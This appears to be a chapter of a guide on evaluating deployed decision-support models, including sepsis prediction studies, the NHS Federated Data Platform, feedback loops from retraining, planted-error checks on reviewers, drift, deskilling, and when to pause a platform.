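In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which each health system can adjust to its own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems. The second version produced the alerts while the first ran silently on the same patients. To compare sites, the researchers found, for each one, the score threshold at which the second version caught 60% of sepsis cases.

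| Health system | AUC, second version | Score that catches 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The first version did worse everywhere, with AUCs from 0.65 to 0.84, but the new model still produced many false alarms. A hospital also couldn't safely copy another's threshold. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases.

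The comparison may also favour the new version. The researchers counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered cultures and given antibiotics, and an alert could prompt them to do both. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could inflate the model's accuracy, although sepsis rates stayed close to their historical levels after the switch.

Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts, avoided this problem with a silent run. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) report in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* that the second version scored patients every 15 minutes for over five months without showing clinicians the scores. The AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis the researchers used.

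The model also performed worse on admitted patients than the overall figures suggest. On the definition used to train it, the AUC was 0.89 across all 198,494 encounters but only 0.75 among patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department. About two-thirds of encounters were emergency visits after which the patient went home, and hardly any of those patients had sepsis. Ranking them below very sick patients is easy and raises the overall AUC, but doctors need more help with the patients they admit.

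None of these studies measured whether patients did better because of the model. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a review, describes a randomised trial that did, for a sepsis warning, with 598 emergency patients. In one group, doctors saw the warning and a pharmacist received an automatic notice. The median wait for antibiotics was 2.3 hours in that group and 3.0 hours in the other. Over 28 days, the median time alive and out of hospital was 24.1 days, compared with 22.5. The trial tested the warning and the pharmacist's notice together, so involving the pharmacist may account for much of the improvement.

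### A trial with three groups

A trial needs to compare staff using the platform with both unassisted staff and the model alone. The comparison with unassisted staff shows whether the platform helps, but it can hide the fact that the model does better alone, as the fake hotel reviews showed.

Analysts don't always have to let the software act to create a model-alone group. If experts can determine the right answer independently, for example by opening a bearing to check for damage, analysts can score the model's recommendations afterwards. If the choice changes the outcome, analysts need to assign choices at random or estimate what would have happened under a different choice. Where the law requires a person to decide, as it did in Colorado, estimation may be the only option.

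A common shortcut is to record each person's initial judgement, show the recommendation and then record the final decision. Most of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used this kind of sequence. Campagner and colleagues need all three verdicts to identify a reliance pattern, but people who commit to an answer first may be less willing to change it. If the real platform will show its recommendation immediately, the trial should include a group that sees it immediately.

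The water company should also decide whether to randomise cases or people. A planner who sees the forecast for half her pumps may learn which signs the forecast relies on and use them to judge the other half, which would make the platform look less useful than it is. Randomising whole depots avoids this but requires more depots and more time.

The company needs a larger trial to detect a smaller difference. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise in correct decisions from 80% to 90%, it needs about 200 cases per group, and for a rise from 88% to 90%, about 3,800. Both figures assume that cases are independent, so the company would need more if a few planners handled all the cases.

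### Measures to keep after launch

Once the platform is in use, the company can ask experts to judge a random sample of recommendations without seeing what the planner chose. They should judge each recommendation on the information available when it was made. If a pump's true risk of failure was 5%, leaving it alone was the right recommendation even if it later failed.

Suppose the experts judge 1,000 recommendations and find 900 right and 100 wrong.

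| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of right recommendations | 855 accepted ÷ 900 right | 95% |
| Acceptance of wrong recommendations | 60 accepted ÷ 100 wrong | 60% |
| Value of overrides | 40 good overrides × £500 saved − 45 bad ones × £200 lost | £11,000 |
| Cost of review time | 1,000 cases × 3 minutes × £40 an hour | £2,000 |

Planners accept most of the wrong recommendations, which the overall acceptance rate of 91.5% doesn't show. Even so, review saves £9,000 in this case after paying for the planners' time. More than half of the overrides are mistakes, but the good ones save more on average than the mistaken ones cost.

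The average time per case can be misleading if planners approve most cases in five seconds and spend 20 minutes on a few. The company should look at the full range of times and check whether the fast approvals are wrong more often.

It should also calculate each measure by group. Suppose 50 of the wrong recommendations concern pumps in towns and 50 concern remote pumps. Planners might catch 30 of the errors about town pumps but only 10 of those about remote pumps, perhaps because they know the town sites. The overall catch rate would be 40%, but the rate would be 60% for town pumps and 20% for remote ones. A hospital should make the same comparison between groups of patients and report how many cases each figure is based on.

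### The NHS Federated Data Platform

The largest public test of a whole platform, rather than a single model, is England's NHS Federated Data Platform, which joins hospitals' operational data and provides tools for scheduling operations, managing waiting lists and planning discharges. A group led by Palantir won the £330 million contract in November 2023. NHS England's *NHS Federated Data Platform uptake and benefits* (2026) reports that 139 hospital trusts were on the platform by the end of May 2026.

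| Tool | Claimed gain | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Theatre scheduling | 111,589 additional patients had procedures | The period before each trust adopted the tool |
| Discharge planning (OPTICA) | 15.25% fewer delay days for patients in hospital for 21 days or more | 12 months before and after adoption |
| Cancer 360 | 6.8% average improvement against the target for diagnosis within 28 days | 12 months before and up to 12 months after, at two trusts |
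| Outpatient waiting lists | Staff requested the removal of 218,389 patients | None, because this is a count |

NHS England says it cannot draw conclusions about cause and effect from the before-and-after comparisons because it did not control for other changes. Palantir has been less cautious, saying the platform "helped deliver 110,000 additional operations", according to TechRadar's *UK NHS chief champions Palantir’s 'outstanding results’ in England*.

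A comparison group could change these figures greatly. Suppose a hospital performs 10,000 operations in the year before it adopts the tool and 10,500 in the year after. If similar hospitals without the tool go from 10,000 to 10,400 over the same period, most of the first hospital's increase probably has another cause, such as extra funding or staff. The best estimate of the tool's effect then falls from 500 extra operations to 100. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the tool.

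Results also differed widely between trusts, which the national totals don't show. According to Digital Health's *FT analysis suggests FDP benefits are very uneven*, the Financial Times used freedom of information data to show that 13 of the 41 trusts using the theatre tool performed fewer procedures after adopting it. A single trust accounted for 84% of the patients flagged for removal from outpatient lists. Changes in the number of procedures, whether up or down, don't prove that the tool caused them. The count of removals doesn't show how many patients still needed their appointment.

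More detailed evidence comes from one early adopter, Chelsea and Westminster Hospital. NHS England's *Measuring the impact* reports that researchers at Imperial College London found theatre use in 2022 was 5.7% higher than they estimated it would have been without the platform. Digital Health's *FDP digital scheduling tool improves theatre utilisation, finds study* describes an evaluation by the hospital trust, in which weekly bookings per session rose from 3.5 to 3.8 in six months. A clinician criticised that evaluation for "critical blind spots and confounding factors". Even if both figures are right, a hospital that volunteers early may be better prepared to benefit than one that joins later.

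The argument over the figures continued in August 2026, when *NHS data counters claims* (Koopman, 2026) responded to findings of "no improvement" with NHS data showing delays down by as much as 28%.

Official reviews so far have not settled whether the platform works. A ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament's *NHS* page gives projected benefits of £777 million and a "Green" rating, the highest, for confidence in delivery, but the rating came from the official responsible for the programme. *Why Palantir's UK Health Data System Matters Beyond Surveillance Fears* (Yan and Sethi, 2026) reports that Parliament's Science, Innovation and Technology Committee urged the government to break the contract. But the demand it quotes from the committee's report is about Palantir's access to patient data, not the tools' effect on care.

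An independent evaluation has begun with the theatre and discharge tools. Imperial College London's *The NHS Federated Data Platform Evaluation Strategy* (2026), a draft plan, relies mainly on interrupted time series. For each trust, the researchers will fit a trend to the months before adoption and check whether results jumped or changed direction afterwards. Where public data allow, they will also compare each trust with similar trusts that have not adopted the tool. If there are no such trusts, they will compare specialties that use the tool heavily with those that use it little. This comparison is weaker because well-organised departments may both use the software more and improve faster.

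The plan's strengths are that the researchers will settle their methods before analysing outcomes, deliberately include trusts where adoption was slow, and treat differences between trusts as a finding. They say random assignment is neither feasible nor appropriate, and that their design can't fully establish causality. With 139 trusts already live, it is too late to randomise most of them. NHS England might have been able to randomise the order in which willing trusts joined, which would have allowed a fair comparison between trusts that had joined and those still waiting.

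The researchers' final report is due in April 2029. According to *Palantir and the NHS*, by the campaign group EveryDoctor, a minister told MPs on 16 November 2026 that the contract would run until March 2029 while the government held a new tender. The government will therefore choose the next supplier without the researchers' results unless they are released earlier.

### Outcomes seen only for the option chosen

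If a crew inspects a pump and it keeps running, nobody knows whether it would have failed otherwise. The bail studies faced the same problem with detained defendants. A company that tests its forecast only on pumps it didn't inspect will learn little about the ones with a high predicted risk.

Missing outcomes can also make the software look better than it is. In the four-site sepsis study, a patient who never received antibiotics could not count as a sepsis case. If both the model and the doctors missed a case, the model's low score would count as correct.

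The water company can fill some of the gap by randomising a few close decisions. At a 5% risk, an inspection loses £80 on average, and at 7.5% it gains £80. If the company tosses a coin to decide whether to inspect each pump in this range, it makes the worse choice half the time, at an average cost of no more than £40 per pump. In return, it can compare similar pumps with and without inspections. It shouldn't do this for a hospital's pump. The result applies only to pumps near the threshold.

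### Retraining a model on decisions it influenced

A successful platform changes the outcomes that analysts later use to judge it. Suppose it correctly forecasts that each of 100 pumps has a 20% risk of failure. Crews inspect all of them and prevent 80% of the failures, so four pumps fail instead of 20. The analysts compare the predicted 20% with the observed 4% and wrongly conclude that the forecast was too high.

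If they retrain it on these records without accounting for the inspections, the new version will predict about 4%. That is below the 6.25% threshold, so crews will stop inspecting the pumps and 20 will fail. The company will save £40,000 on inspections but lose £128,000 to the extra failures. After another year of data, the forecast will rise again, and the cycle can repeat.

*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* reproduced the first half of this cycle with a published hospital model. The researchers simulated doctors treating patients the model had flagged by changing some bad outcomes to good ones. As treatment became more frequent and effective, the model's measured accuracy fell sharply, although its ability to predict had not changed. A hospital that relied on the measured accuracy alone might abandon a useful model.

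The opposite error is more dangerous. If the platform predicts that an old pump will fail whatever anyone does, the company may stop maintaining it, and the pump will fail as predicted. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows mathematically that a model can harm patients in this way and still rank them well by risk after launch. The paper also shows that a model that is well calibrated before and after launch is not useful for deciding on treatment. If 20% of the pumps given a 20% risk still fail once crews are using the forecast, the crews' inspections are not preventing failures.

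To avoid both errors, the company should record every inspection along with the prediction that prompted it, and keep a group of cases where the forecast did not influence the choice. It should judge the platform by comparing total failures and costs with those of a similar group, and use predictive accuracy to investigate causes. A new version of the forecast should have its own silent run before it replaces the old one.

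### Checking reviewers with planted errors

Real errors are often rare and may take months to surface, so a company can plant errors to measure how attentive its reviewers are. Airport security does this by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage.

The invented health insurer, whose platform makes 4,000 recommendations a day, could run the check in five steps:

1. Experts write 100 wrong recommendations that resemble past errors, using copies of old cases with new names.
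2. They also prepare 100 correct ones, to measure false alarms.
3. The platform mixes a few of each into the reviewers' normal work every day for a month.
4. A hidden mark blocks every planted case from taking effect, whatever the reviewer clicks.
5. The platform tells the reviewer afterwards and removes the case from the ordinary statistics.

The insurer should plant errors only in copies of cases, because an error in a live case could delay a patient's treatment. It should also test the block in step 4 before involving any reviewers, and tell staff that it runs this kind of check.

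Suppose the reviewers catch 60 of the 100 errors. The 95% confidence interval for their true catch rate is about 50% to 69%. If 2% of the 4,000 daily recommendations are wrong, the platform makes 80 errors a day.

| Review | Errors reviewed | Errors caught | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every case | 80 | 48 | 32 |
| A random 12% of cases | 9.6 | 5.8 | About 74 |

With full review, about 25 to 40 errors a day would get through, based on the interval. The insurer doesn't have enough reviewers to check every case, so the realistic figure is about 74 a day unless it can direct reviews to riskier cases.

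Without correct cases, the test would be misleading, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted error. Suppose reviewers reject 10 of the 100 correct cases. Full review would then stop 48 errors a day but also block 392 correct recommendations.

Planted errors measure only the kinds of mistake that someone thought to plant. Reviewers may also become more alert if they see more errors than usual, so the insurer should keep the number low and change the examples. Managers should use the results to fix the screen or the workload. If managers punish individuals over the results, reviewers will have a reason to reject anything that looks like a test.

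### Drift

Drift is a change in the data, or in how the data relate to outcomes, that makes a model less accurate over time. A new type of sensor might give higher vibration readings for the same motor, or ageing motors might fail more often at the same vibration level.

Changes in the inputs appear first, so the company can track missing readings and the share of pumps above the threshold every week. Changes in outcomes take longer to confirm. If the forecast implies 50 failures in a year among pumps left alone and 70 occur, a total that high would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. A total of 55 could easily be due to chance. Dutta and colleagues checked their sepsis model every week for five months and detected no drift, but that period is too short to rule out slower changes.

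### Loss of skill

People's performance can change too. In the colonoscopy study mentioned earlier, published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025, Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced AI to help find polyps. The share that found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the introduction to 22.4% of 648 in the three months after. All 19 doctors were experienced.

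Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out that the total number of colonoscopies nearly doubled after the AI was introduced, so heavier workloads might explain the fall. Examinations with AI in the later period found precancerous growths in 25.3% of cases, also below the earlier rate without it, so the patients or working conditions may have changed. Three months is also a short time for experts to lose a skill, although they could quickly get used to waiting for the software to highlight something.

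The finding is uncertain, but a precaution would take little effort. The water company could hide the forecast for a random 5% of routine cases and have planners decide without it. This would keep planners in practice, and comparing these decisions over time would show whether they are getting worse at working without the forecast. Planners should see the forecast after they decide, so that they don't miss a serious risk.

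### When to pause the platform

Before launch, the company should set the conditions under which it would pause the platform, because afterwards people will have reasons to keep it running. Wong and colleagues wanted to run both versions of Epic's model silently but couldn't, because the hospitals depended on them for patient care. More than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025, four years after the Michigan results. In England, the government said it had to extend the Palantir contract to protect continuity of care.

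| Condition | What to pause | When to restart |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of pumps have no recent vibration data | Recommendations for those pumps | The data feed works and staff have checked the backlog |
| Failures exceed the forecast by more than chance would explain | "Leave alone" recommendations | A corrected forecast passes a silent run |
| Reviewers catch fewer than half of the planted errors | Actions that rely on their approval | A new check shows that the catch rate has recovered |
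| The platform takes an action that nobody authorised | All write-back | Engineers find the cause and test the fix |

The percentages are examples, and each company should set its own according to how serious an error would be. Any planner should be able to pause the platform without asking permission, but restarting it should take two people, including the head of maintenance. Pausing write-back doesn't cancel orders already sent, so someone must also contact the crews and suppliers.

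The planners then need another way to work. The company could save each day's inspection list outside the platform, along with contact details and a one-page rule based on each pump's age, last inspection and hand-held vibration reading. Planners working by hand will handle fewer cases, so the rule should put hospitals first and name the routine visits that can wait. A half-day drill twice a year would show whether the saved list opens and whether new staff can follow the rule.

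Before restarting, staff should enter the inspections they arranged by hand, or the platform may order them again. They should also mark those decisions as made without the forecast, so that analysts can use them later to test the model on outcomes it did not influence.
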